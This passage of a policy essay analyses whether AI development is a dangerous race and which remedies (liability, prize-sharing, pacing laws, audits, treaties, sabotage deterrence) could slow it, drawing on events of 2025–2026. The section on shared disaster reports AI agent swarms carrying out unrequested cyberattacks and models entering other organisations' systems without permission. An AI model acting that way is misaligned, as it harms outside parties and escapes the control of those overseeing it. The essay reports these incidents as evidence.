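The treaty might have succeeded for several other reasons. A small number of companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, expected to be able to sell substitutes. The US government calculated that cutting CFCs would benefit the country even if others did nothing, so the most important party may never have faced a prisoner's dilemma. From 1990, richer countries also paid poorer ones to cut CFCs. Because all of this happened at about the same time, we can't tell from one treaty how much each factor contributed.

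The Montreal Protocol succeeded without a precisely known threshold for disaster, while the students in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments needed one when fear of disaster was their only reason to cooperate. Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that when the threshold is uncertain, countries need another way to enforce an agreement, and they give the protocol's trade restrictions as an example.

The Montreal Protocol is weaker evidence about races. A country that kept making CFCs saved some money but gained no lasting advantage over the countries that stopped. Companies did compete to develop substitutes, but moving quickly helped protect the ozone layer. The temptation to defect would be much stronger with a technology that could give its first owner wealth or military power, and governments trying to restrain it might have to threaten far larger penalties than the loss of some trade.

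## Is AI development such a race, and which options is it closing?

AI may give its first owner that kind of wealth or military power. Models of a dangerous race usually assume a large prize for arriving first, rivals who respond to each other, a disaster that would harm everyone, and little trust. The events of 2025 and 2026 fit some of these assumptions better than others, and the fit differs between the two current contests, one among American companies and the other between the United States and China.

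### How much is first place worth?

A lot of money is at stake. At Davos in January 2026, Amodei said that Anthropic's yearly revenue grew from $100 million to $1 billion in 2024, and to $10 billion in 2025, according to a World Economic Forum transcript. Karpf (2026) writes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the company boasts of a $30 trillion total market. But a big market destroys the value of waiting only if the winner keeps far more of it than the followers do.

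So far, leads in AI development have not lasted. The moderator at Davos recalled that Google DeepMind had seemed to lag behind OpenAI a year earlier, and Hassabis replied that DeepMind was now back at the top of the rankings. By September, Karpf thought Anthropic was winning. The competition looks more like Weeds's patent race, where a firm that starts second may still finish first, than a contest with one permanent winner.

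The argument that the winner of an AI race could keep its lead permanently depends on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. Suppose one company is three months ahead of another, and only the leader doubles its speed. After a year, it will be ahead by 15 months of work at the old speed. At Davos, Hassabis said he did not expect AI to be a "normal technology", but that it was unknown whether AI systems could improve themselves entirely without humans. Companies may race for a permanent lead merely because they think one is possible.

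### Has AI begun to speed up its own development?

The best outside evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems. After examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the increase was probably due to AI's help with research. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times, so the true increase could be modest or very large. He adds that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that their expectations biased the result.

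Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted some of the most important findings. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, writing that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster" (quoted in ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). If he is right, competition makes it harder for the public to learn how quickly AI companies are advancing.

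Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, includes a threshold for this kind of acceleration. One way to meet it is for the company to observe or expect progress at twice the previous rate, plausibly because of automated research. If a year's work used to multiply a model's effective scale by 9, it would now multiply it by 81, which would have taken two years at the old rate.

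On November 9, Anthropic said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The next day, it told investors that the company had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic based the second statement on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the first is about a single model and the second is about where the company's research is heading.

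METR's estimate covers only one company. In September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI was starting to speed up its own development across the industry. If all companies accelerate together, nobody gains a permanent lead, but existing leads become easier to lose. In the example above, a follower that doubled its speed when the leader did could cover the three-month gap in six weeks.

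### How do rivals affect each other's safety policies?

Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that earlier versions of the company's policy set out the precautions needed at each level of capability, and that Anthropic committed to pause if it could not meet them. Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026. An executive said it made no sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

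The change was smaller than it may sound. In a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic insider notes that the company could always revise the policy. Earlier versions warned that the company might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

The version in force since July 8, 2026 describes the difficulty as a collective action problem. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It adds that this has not happened yet. An appendix lists what the company will do in three situations. A "highly capable" model here means one that crosses the threshold for automated research:

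| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| It has or will imminently have a highly capable model, and clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can make a strong safety argument | Delay as needed until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs |
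| It has strong evidence that a competitor uses a much better precaution, which Anthropic could adopt at a similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

Promising to be careful if every rival is careful makes sense in an assurance game, but a single careless rival releases Anthropic from the promise. If four rivals each had an independent 80% chance of meeting the standard, the chance that all four met it would be 41%. Anthropic also expects to often lack the information to tell whether any of these situations applies.

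None of the commitments covers a close race against a careless rival, which is when restraint is hardest and, in most of the models, the danger is greatest. The company says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but it does not promise to.

Rivals can also copy each other's caution. Amodei's September essay committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised the same later that day. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this kind of competition a "Race to the Top". When people join Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, he tells them to explain this to the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He has an obvious interest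 in telling this story, but Altman's promise is public. Matching a rival's audits is much easier than matching a pause that might lose a company its lead.

### Would a disaster harm everyone?

The incidents of 2026 show that one company's failure can harm outsiders. In one involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for and that were unrelated to their task. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), Anthropic has reported four cases in which its models got into other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta has disclosed a testing incident.

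Amodei accepts that the Hugging Face incident did minimal damage, but he worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is one well-informed person's forecast, and the incidents so far don't show whether it is right.

Even if he is right, this would not quite match the shared disaster in the models, where each racer loses as much as its rival, because most of the victims would have no stake in either company. A company that expected to bear 1% of $200 billion in damage would weigh a loss of only $2 billion against the much larger market it hopes to win. The threat of a moderate disaster may therefore restrain companies less than the models imply, unless the law makes them pay for the damage. Human extinction would be a fully shared disaster, but the evidence for that risk consists of arguments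 and expert opinion.

### How much do the parties trust one another?

When the moderator at Davos suggested that Amodei could slow down, Amodei replied that "geopolitical adversaries" were building the same technology at a similar pace. He argued that if the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, only the competition between him and Hassabis would remain, and he was "very confident" that the two of them could work that out. On this view, the companies are in an assurance game and trust each other fairly well, but they are caught up in a contest between states that don't trust each other.

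The companies' reactions in September partly support him. The Indian Express reports that Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk, who runs the rival lab xAI, agreed with Amodei that the pace should be slower. If they meant it, they would rather all slow down than all race. But pledges can be unreliable, as they were in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment when groups did not know exactly where the danger lay. Connor Martin warns in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, a Council on Foreign Relations analysis, that the industry's competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely.

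On September 29, President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term Trump now uses for AI. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino describes four layers of protection that companies should set up:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use
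- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, the accord is not legally enforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding". Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign.

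None of the four layers limits how fast a company may develop AI, so a signatory could keep every promise and still race. The agreement may build trust mainly through its audits and regular meetings, which could help the companies find out whether their rivals are serious.

There is less sign of trust between the two governments. Amodei welcomes a hotline for reporting AI incidents that the White House arranged with China in September. But on October 2, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that the president had turned down calls for closer cooperation. According to Open Magazine's *AI’s Brake War* (2026), he had also warned that tighter safety rules could give China an edge. When Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but he gave no details. China's account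 of the talks said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

A hotline can stop an accident from turning into a crisis, but it does not show either side how fast the other is moving. One expert in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks slowing the AI race could be even harder than negotiating the nuclear treaties of the Cold War.

### Is "race" a misleading description?

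Some people don't think the speed is mainly harmful. If AI cures diseases, a delay will mean that more people die before the cures arrive. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. He still wants to slow down, because he expects progress to remain fast and thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. Whether the delay would be worthwhile depends on how much safer it would make AI, which nobody has measured.

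The American lead over China in AI is not large enough to remove the pressure to hurry. At Davos, according to iAfrica's *Tech Leaders at Davos Frame AI as a Geopolitical Weapon*, Hassabis said Chinese companies might be only six months behind, but had yet to show that they could innovate beyond the frontier. A follower that can copy but not overtake is less of a threat to the leader. But in November, Amodei put the American lead over Chinese models at rarely more than 6 to 12 months, so the extra year or two he hopes for would use up all of it.

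The most common suspicion is that talk of a race, or of a pause, serves the companies already ahead. Karpf believes Amodei's concern is genuine but secondary to his commercial ambitions. He thinks every part of Amodei's plan would benefit Anthropic, which could revise any part that got in its way. He notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's public share sale, which went ahead in November. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argues in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) that regulating frontier companies would let the incumbents write the rules and shut others out.

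These critics give good reasons not to let the companies design their own regulation, but they do not show that the danger is invented, since a company can profit from a true warning. Talk of a race can be just as self-serving. A company can cite competition with China to avoid regulation, or to persuade the government to stop its rivals from buying chips. The companies' actions when caution would hurt their business are therefore better evidence than their statements.

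### Is there still time to test new systems?

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) appeared on November 5, but the models it assessed dated from July 15, sixteen weeks earlier. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low, but also thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. If the pace of progress has doubled, those sixteen weeks brought as much change as thirty-two weeks did before.

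The public's information can lag further behind. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, and each report can describe the company as it was up to 30 days earlier. Just before a new report comes out, the last one may be about seven months out of date. The company also promises to publish a separate analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds.

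This is fairly strong evidence that the time for testing is shrinking at one company. It is less clear that competition is the cause, because AI would speed up research even at a company with no rivals. Competition can also slow progress. In *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* (Albergotti, 2026), Hassabis says that commercial pressure has made companies share less of their research. Albergotti counts this secrecy, along with memory chip shortages, among the things holding AI back.

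Companies can also still choose to make time for safety. OpenAI paused training of its GPT-6 Astra model for just over two weeks before releasing it to a limited set of users. Anthropic has delayed the first stage of training its next model from November to January. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, the delay helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

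### Can a company take a model back?

A company can switch off a model that it keeps on its own computers, but it cannot recall copies that other people have downloaded or stolen. If developers six months behind the leaders let anyone download their models, models as capable as today's best will be publicly available in about six months, and nobody will be able to recall them, even if the leaders release nothing.

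Such a release is almost certainly irreversible, but the evidence that racing causes it is weak. iAfrica reports that Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, sees American companies moving towards more closed systems. He wants Europe to invest in open models so that it does not have to depend on Chinese ones. Competition can therefore encourage leading developers to keep their models closed while encouraging others to release theirs openly.

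Racing probably does more to increase the risk of theft, because a rival's model is worth more when the race is close. Anthropic recommends that companies with AI capable of automating research protect it even against the most capable governments. Anthropic itself promises only to carry out ambitious research projects aimed at unprecedented levels of security, not to meet that standard.

### Can anyone still slow down alone?

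Anthropic's six-week delay shows that a company can still do this for a short time. Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest rival, six weeks would use up almost half of its lead. Against a Chinese rival 6 to 12 months behind, it would use up 12% to 23%.

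Investors did not visibly punish Anthropic for the delay. Its shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day Amodei announced it, although other news could have affected the price. Its competitor Google still released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, after Hassabis had endorsed a slower pace. Google may have finished training some of them earlier, so the releases do not show that it ignored him.

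The evidence that this option is narrowing is good but limited. Anthropic no longer promises to stop alone, and its explanation closely matches the race models. Yet it has since slowed down without waiting for anyone else. A leading company can apparently still accept a delay of weeks, but nobody has tried a delay of a year. As progress gets faster, each week of delay puts a company further behind if its rivals speed up too.

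### Is there still room for a public decision?

AI companies currently make most of the decisions. Anthropic may judge that the industry as a whole is creating a high level of risk and still go ahead, partly on the grounds that its rivals would create much of that risk anyway. If that argument plays a major role in the decision, Anthropic requires its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve it, but no public body has to. The accord creates no new legal requirements, and Trump has told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

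The US government has not used this option, but Congress can still pass laws, and Amodei has asked it to. Albergotti describes candidates campaigning against AI and residents organising against data centres, so the public can still object. The evidence that the race is closing off public choice is weaker than the evidence about testing, and rests mostly on an argument about speed and secrecy. Legislators need to know how fast AI is improving before they can decide whether to slow it down. In Anthropic's case, they would lack some of the findings that most informed METR's conclusions about risk.

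## Which remedies could work, and what does each require?

A remedy has to change at least one of the things that keep a race going: what the parties stand to gain or lose, how fast each is free to go, and what each expects the others to do. Some remedies work even in a prisoner's dilemma, while others work only in an assurance game. In a multipolar trap, a remedy must also keep careful competitors from being displaced by careless ones.

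### Making whoever causes a disaster pay

In Tan's model, a disaster harms leader and follower equally, so it drops out when a party compares the two roles. A penalty that only the leader pays does not drop out. If the leader owes a penalty *F* when its system fails, the prize above which leading beats following becomes

*V* = (*I* + (1 − π)*F*) / ((1 − 2*S*)π)

In the earlier example, a disaster causes each party a loss of 10, the deployment cost *I* is 1, the chance π that the system is safe is 50%, and the follower's share of the prize *S* is 0. Without a penalty, leading is better than following once the prize exceeds 2, and each unit of penalty raises that threshold by 1. The two parties together break even only at a prize of 22, so the penalty has to be 20, twice the loss that each party suffers. Tan calls this the double liability rule.

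The penalty is double each party's loss only because the model has two parties. If a disaster harmed ten parties equally, the penalty would be ten times each party's loss by the same reasoning. The penalty should match the total harm, including the harm to bystanders.

The rule ensures that nobody deploys out of fear of coming second until the prize covers the expected harm to both parties. Tan goes slightly too far in saying that it eliminates the suicide region, in which parties deploy at a loss because of this fear. At a prize of 22, a leader that faces the penalty can expect −5, and so can a follower, so fear can still push a party into a losing move.

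Nobody could collect the penalty after human extinction, and after a smaller disaster the company responsible might be bankrupt. Tan therefore wants developers to hand over the money in advance, either to an independent custodian or through a catastrophe bond. A developer would get its deposit back after a safe deployment, but would lose it for deploying a system without an independent safety certificate, even if no disaster followed.

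This design might need a smaller deposit than the double liability rule implies, because that rule applies the penalty only when a system fails. If a developer were certain to lose its deposit for deploying without a certificate, a deposit of 10 would deter it as much as a penalty of 20 that applied half the time.

Tan accepts that no company or state could post a deposit as large as the cost of global ruin. Smaller deposits would still help, mainly against disasters that people would survive. But a developer that expected to dominate the world might willingly forfeit the money, and no authority could easily demand a deposit from a superpower. The remedy therefore suits a race between companies better than one between states.

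Ordinary civil liability is a weaker version of the same idea. Amodei, quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), argues that AI companies should remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they obeyed every safety regulation. Both writers think liability is not enough without regulation. One reason is that a company can lose only what it owns. For a company worth $500 billion, liability for a $5 trillion disaster is no more of a deterrent than liability for a $500 billion one.

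### Sharing the prize

A race also becomes less urgent if coming second is less painful. Tan draws on the idea of a windfall clause, which is a promise made in advance to share any extraordinarily large profits from AI. In the same example, without a penalty, the follower's share has this effect:

| Follower's share of the prize | Prize above which leading beats following |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2 |
| 25% | 4 |
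| 40% | 10 |
| 45.5% | 22 |
| 50% | None |

Giving the follower a modest share of the prize achieves little. To prevent deployment before the prize reaches 22, the follower has to get about 45% of it, and for a disaster of size 100 the required share is 49.5%. Sharing the prize works better when combined with a penalty. If the follower gets a quarter of the prize, a penalty of 9 is enough, down from 20 without sharing.

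Sharing the prize too evenly can also cause excess delay. With an even split, the leader pays the whole cost of deployment but gets no more of the prize than the follower, so each party would rather the other went first, even if the system is perfectly safe. Tan would accept some excess delay because the parties can recover from it but not from ruin.

The quotas that ended the race for halibut are an encouraging precedent for prize-sharing, but officials divided the catch before anyone went fishing. A windfall clause relies on the winner to pay after the race, and a winner as dominant as the one Tan describes could refuse. Fearon identified the same commitment problem in bargaining between states. Companies could exchange shares in advance, but they would still need courts strong enough to make the winner honour those shares. Prize-sharing, too, is more promising for companies than for states,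 because military power is harder to share than money.

### Limiting everyone's speed, or only one's own

Gan compares a rule that binds every AI lab with a single lab's decision to slow down. When three labs race, each puts 50% of its computing power into capability research, and the probability of catastrophe is 75%. The table shows what happens if one lab cuts its share and the others respond as they like, and what happens if all three make the same cut:

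| Share of computing power after the cut | Rivals' share if one lab cuts alone | Catastrophe if one lab cuts alone | Catastrophe if all three cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

A lab that acts alone achieves only 27% to 30% of what the common rule would. Its rivals slow down a little, but only if the prize is large enough. In Gan's main case, the prize is worth three times what each lab has at stake apart from it. If it were worth less than that, rivals would respond to a small cut by going faster.

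Gan also argues that the labs could not solve the problem by all promising to slow down. At the 0.06% share, one more month of delay adds far less safety than a lab acting on its own would need to justify waiting, so each lab would speed up again.

That conclusion depends on Gan's assumption that labs choose one speed for the whole period, which means they can't punish a lab that breaks its promise. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can punish cheating, and when the danger is great enough, they keep to a safe pace because each knows that cheating would restart the race. A voluntary limit therefore has a better chance than Gan suggests if the firms can see one another's progress.

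A common rule needs a measure of speed that officials can check, and authority over every serious competitor. The research share in Gan's model would be a poor measure in practice, because a company could describe some of its research as customer service.

### Why audits alone leave the race going

The four layers of checks in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence do not limit how fast labs develop AI, so in Gan's model each lab gains as much from getting ahead as it did before the accord.

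Audits that make AI safer can even lead labs to go faster. Suppose the audits made safety research 25% more productive. If the labs kept the same speed, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But the labs would raise their research share from 50% to 61%, so the probability would fall only to 66%. If safety research became twice as productive, the probability would fall to 44%, instead of the 32% it would reach if the labs did not speed up.

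Audits that improved safety research this much would still be well worth having, since racing undoes only about a quarter to a third of the benefit. It is unclear whether the accord's audits would improve it that much. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets up no common auditor or single testing method and does not require companies to publish the results.

Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the signed text, which adds that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Gan replies that a law requiring the same four layers would still let each company choose its speed.

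### Removing the contest

Gan finds that labs would slow down without any limit if each published all its capability findings at once, so that they all worked from the same frontier. No lab could get ahead, so moving faster would no longer improve its chance of winning the prize.

Publication would also make each lab take full account of the danger. Without it, one of three labs that speeds up gets the full benefit of arriving earlier but bears only a third of the expected loss to the industry. When the labs share a frontier through publication, one lab's extra research brings everyone's arrival forward by a third as much as if all three had sped up, and adds a third as much danger. The lab then faces the same trade-off as the whole industry, so it chooses the slow pace that a common rule would set.

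Real open-source releases fall well short of this. Companies usually publish after a delay, and in Gan's calibration a three-month head start improves a lab's odds against a rival by about 25%. They also keep some research private, which gives them a reason to race on the unshared work. Published findings also reach foreign rivals, which Gan's model leaves out, and people who would misuse them. A company that released its best AI model to calm the race could not take it back if the release failed to do so.

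Merging the competitors is a simpler way to end the contest. In Gan's model, the danger decreases as the number of labs decreases. For a single lab, the formula gives the same pace as a common rule, and so the same probability of 6%.

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The charter left the details to case-by-case agreements, so a rival could not be sure when the promise would apply.

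Merging all serious competitors into a single project requires someone with the power to persuade or force them to join. A national project would end only the domestic race, and other states might speed up if they took it for a military programme. The people running a merged project would still ignore harm to those with no stake in it, and the merger would concentrate power over the technology in very few hands.

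### Helping rivals trust each other

In an assurance game, it may be enough to show each side what the other is doing. Suppose A will hold back if it thinks B is at least 50% likely to do the same, but currently puts the chance at 40%. Suppose also that an evaluator working inside B's company always recognises restraint and misses cheating one time in five. If the evaluator reports that B is holding back, A should raise its estimate to 77%. Even an evaluator who caught only one cheat in three would raise it to the 50% A needs.

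The embedded evaluators Amodei proposes would have the same sort of access as employees and could examine how a company trains its models as well as the finished product. He compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying they can check a company's practices "at the level of nuts and bolts". Anthropic has already begun working with such evaluators.

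A company's rivals will trust evaluators' reports about it only if they can read the reports, or if someone they trust can. An evaluator who reports only to the company may make it safer, but its rivals won't know what the evaluator found.

The evaluators must also be independent. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* objects that METR has received money from a funder whose co-founder now works at Anthropic, and that Anthropic is paying another evaluator, Accenture, $1 billion over five years. A rival could cite both payments as reasons to doubt the evaluators' findings, though neither shows that the findings are wrong. A regulator could meet the objection by choosing the evaluators and paying them from a levy on all the companies.

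In a prisoner's dilemma, learning that B is holding back doesn't give A a reason to do the same. Inspection still matters because it lets someone else impose a penalty. Tan's deposits, for example, would be useless if nobody could check whether a system deserved its safety certificate.

Parties can also make promises that bind them only if enough others join. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, mutual restraint is worth 3 to each party, a mutual race 2, and racing alone 4. Suppose both can sign a contract to hold back that takes effect only if both sign. A party that signs gets 3 if the other also signs and 2 if the other refuses. A party that refuses gets 2 either way, so signing never leaves a party worse off.

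Once the contract takes effect, though, each party could get a payoff of 4 by breaking it, so someone must be able to enforce it. In an assurance game, each party would want to keep the contract even without enforcement, as long as it could see that the other was keeping it.

With more than two parties, it is hard to decide how many must join before an agreement takes effect. Suppose four companies each have an independent 80% chance of joining. Requiring three of them instead of all four would double the chance of success, from 41% to 82%, but the three might then have to hold back while the fourth raced. The Montreal Protocol addressed this problem by requiring ratification by at least eleven countries that together accounted for two thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals it restricted.

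### What Amodei proposes

Amodei's plan for "pacing the frontier" combines several of these remedies. His September essay set out three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

- Every leading AI company admits embedded evaluators. Anthropic has promised to do this whatever its rivals do.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law stands in the way.
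- Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

In November, Amodei outlined a law based on five principles. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes what each would require of the leading companies:

| Principle | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Companies assess a new frontier model when they start to train it or use it internally, not only when they release it, and report serious incidents |
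| Testing and auditing | Government agencies or licensed outsiders test the models, and regulators can block training, internal use or release if the risk is unacceptable |
| Embedded evaluators | Every leading company gives outside evaluators access like that of an employee |
| A limit on self-improvement | Companies wait 60 to 90 days before they use a much more capable model to help build the next one, except for safety work, and an agency can extend the wait |
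| Pacing | An agency blocks the training or deployment of models that pass certain levels of capability unless safety has improved to match |

The last two principles come closest to a common speed limit. A 90-day wait would allow at most about four large steps a year, and a 60-day wait about six, however fast the AI could work. A company that takes a year to build each model would take up to a quarter longer, while one whose AI could build a successor in a week would have to slow down far more. The rule would therefore slow companies most when self-improvement was fastest, which is also when people would otherwise have the least time to test each model.

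Companies could get around the rule by taking fewer but larger steps, or steps too small to count as "much more capable", so the agency would need a good definition. Anthropic is already trying a shorter, 14-day wait, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). A 14-day wait would still allow 26 steps a year.

The fifth principle resembles Fudenberg and Koh's pacing, except that real companies do not know exactly where the safe limit is, and Amodei's essay suggests no figures. An official threshold would give every company the same limit to observe and the agency a limit to enforce, though it would not remove that uncertainty.

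Anthropic's own draft bill, which it showed to members of Congress before the November essay, is much weaker. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the government could block a model only by going to a federal judge. The model would have to pose a near-term risk of either more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, and that risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.

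The bill would also override some state laws, whereas the essay says states should be free to go further in most areas. Anthropic may have changed its mind since writing the bill, but both texts are relevant to judging its support for strict rules.

Congress has not yet passed any such law. Tam's *United States* describes several bipartisan proposals that would require independent audits or allow the shutdown of dangerous systems. At the state level, California already requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, and Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028. Like the accord, these rules could make companies more careful without slowing them down.

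### Can companies legally agree to slow down?

Until Congress acts, American companies could set a common pace only by agreement, and competition law may forbid that. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that the Sherman Act bans unreasonable restraints of trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms. But if competitors agree simply to limit output, courts treat the agreement as illegal without this weighing, and a good safety argument would probably not change that. Companies would face less legal risk if they did safety research together and each set its own timetable.

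*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on September 18 for allegedly agreeing to slow AI development. The plaintiffs do not allege that the safety concerns are fake, and their case rests on public statements rather than leaked documents. Amodei wrote in an essay that some conversations about safety would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman replied that OpenAI would not wait for one. The plaintiffs treat the essay as an offer and the reply as an acceptance. Even if the plaintiffs lose, the case already gives companies a reason to avoid conversations that might build trust between them.

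*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports one attempt to change the law. Federal officials are sceptical of an exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, as saying that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". The head of the Justice Department's antitrust division suggested that existing law already leaves room for cooperation on safety. That may be true of sharing information about vulnerabilities, which resembles the sharing of cyber-threat information that officials approved in 2014, but it is much less clear that the law allows companies to agree on the pace of AI development.

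The officials have good reason to be careful, because a pact to slow down looks much like a cartel's agreement to produce less. The companies that benefit from the pact would also be the main source of evidence for the danger that justified it.

The best way around the problem is for the government to set the limit. A company that obeys a law is not making a deal with its rivals. The law also binds companies that would have refused the deal, which is why Amodei calls regulation the most effective method.

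### Agreements between states

An American law would not bind Chinese companies, so limiting both countries would require a treaty, with each side able to check the other's compliance. Training a leading AI model takes so many specialised chips and so much electricity that inspectors could find the main data centres and count the chips. It is harder to tell whether the chips are training a new model or serving customers, and better methods may later let a smaller data centre do the same work. Arms negotiators had a similar problem with missiles that carried several warheads. Monitoring built into the chips might help, if each side trusted the equipment.

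How strict the checks must be depends on which game the states are playing. In Roussel and colleagues' model, evenly matched states are in an assurance game, where each prefers to pause if the other does, when the harm from losing control is between about 1.6 and 8.9 times the value of a safe win. A treaty that let each side verify the other's pause could then be enough. Below 1.6, each side would gain by cheating, so the treaty would also need penalties.

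Amodei's third step also faces a difficulty in the model. It combines talks with China and strict controls on chip exports, which are meant to widen the American lead. When one state is far ahead in the model and the harm is below about 3.6, the state that is behind will race even if the leader pauses. At a harm of 3, for example, a pause could hold between two equal states but not between two very unequal ones. Above 3.6, a wide lead makes a pause more secure. The controls could therefore help or hurt a treaty, depending on how dangerous both governments think the technology is. The United States could also offer to relax the controls as a reward for compliance.

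### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

If states can't agree, they might still deter each other. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a system called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage its project. They could start with spying and covert cyberattacks to spoil a training run, then bomb the data centres if that failed. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that leading states are already in roughly this position. They want governments to make it more stable, for example by building data centres far from cities and making clear in advance how they would respond to a bid for dominance.

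Sabotage works by reducing the gain from racing alone. Suppose successful sabotage cuts the racer's payoff in the prisoner's dilemma above from 4 to 1. A state then does better to hold back if its rival has more than a one-in-three chance of detecting and stopping its project.

Critics, including researchers at RAND, doubt that states could carry out such a threat reliably or safely. A breakthrough inside a data centre is much harder to detect than a nuclear attack. Suppose there is a 5% chance at any given time that a rival is close to a decisive advance. Suppose also that spies recognise this 90% of the time when it is true, and raise a false alarm 10% of the time when it is not. Only 32% of alarms would then be correct, so about two out of three attacks prompted by an alarm would hit a project that was not close to a decisive advance.

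The other main objection is that sabotage could escalate. A cyberattack may delay a project by only a few weeks, and the targeted state could respond by spreading its work over hidden or fortified sites. Bombing would do more damage but might start a war between nuclear powers, so a rival might not believe the threat. Nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation after an attack, whereas a state has to carry out this kind of sabotage first, based on a guess about what its rival is about to do. If states can do so cheaply and anonymously, they move closer to the conditions of a dark forest.

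Despite these objections, the threat of sabotage could still make a government hesitate. It might also make inspections more attractive, since a state that could prove it was not seeking dominance would be less likely to be attacked. But the threat is a dangerous substitute for verification, because it depends on much of the same information and does more harm when that information is wrong.

### Which remedy suits which problem?

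| Remedy | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game | Selection among many competitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability or deposits | Works if the penalty outweighs the gain from racing | Helps by making racing less tempting | Works if careless competitors end up earning less than careful ones |
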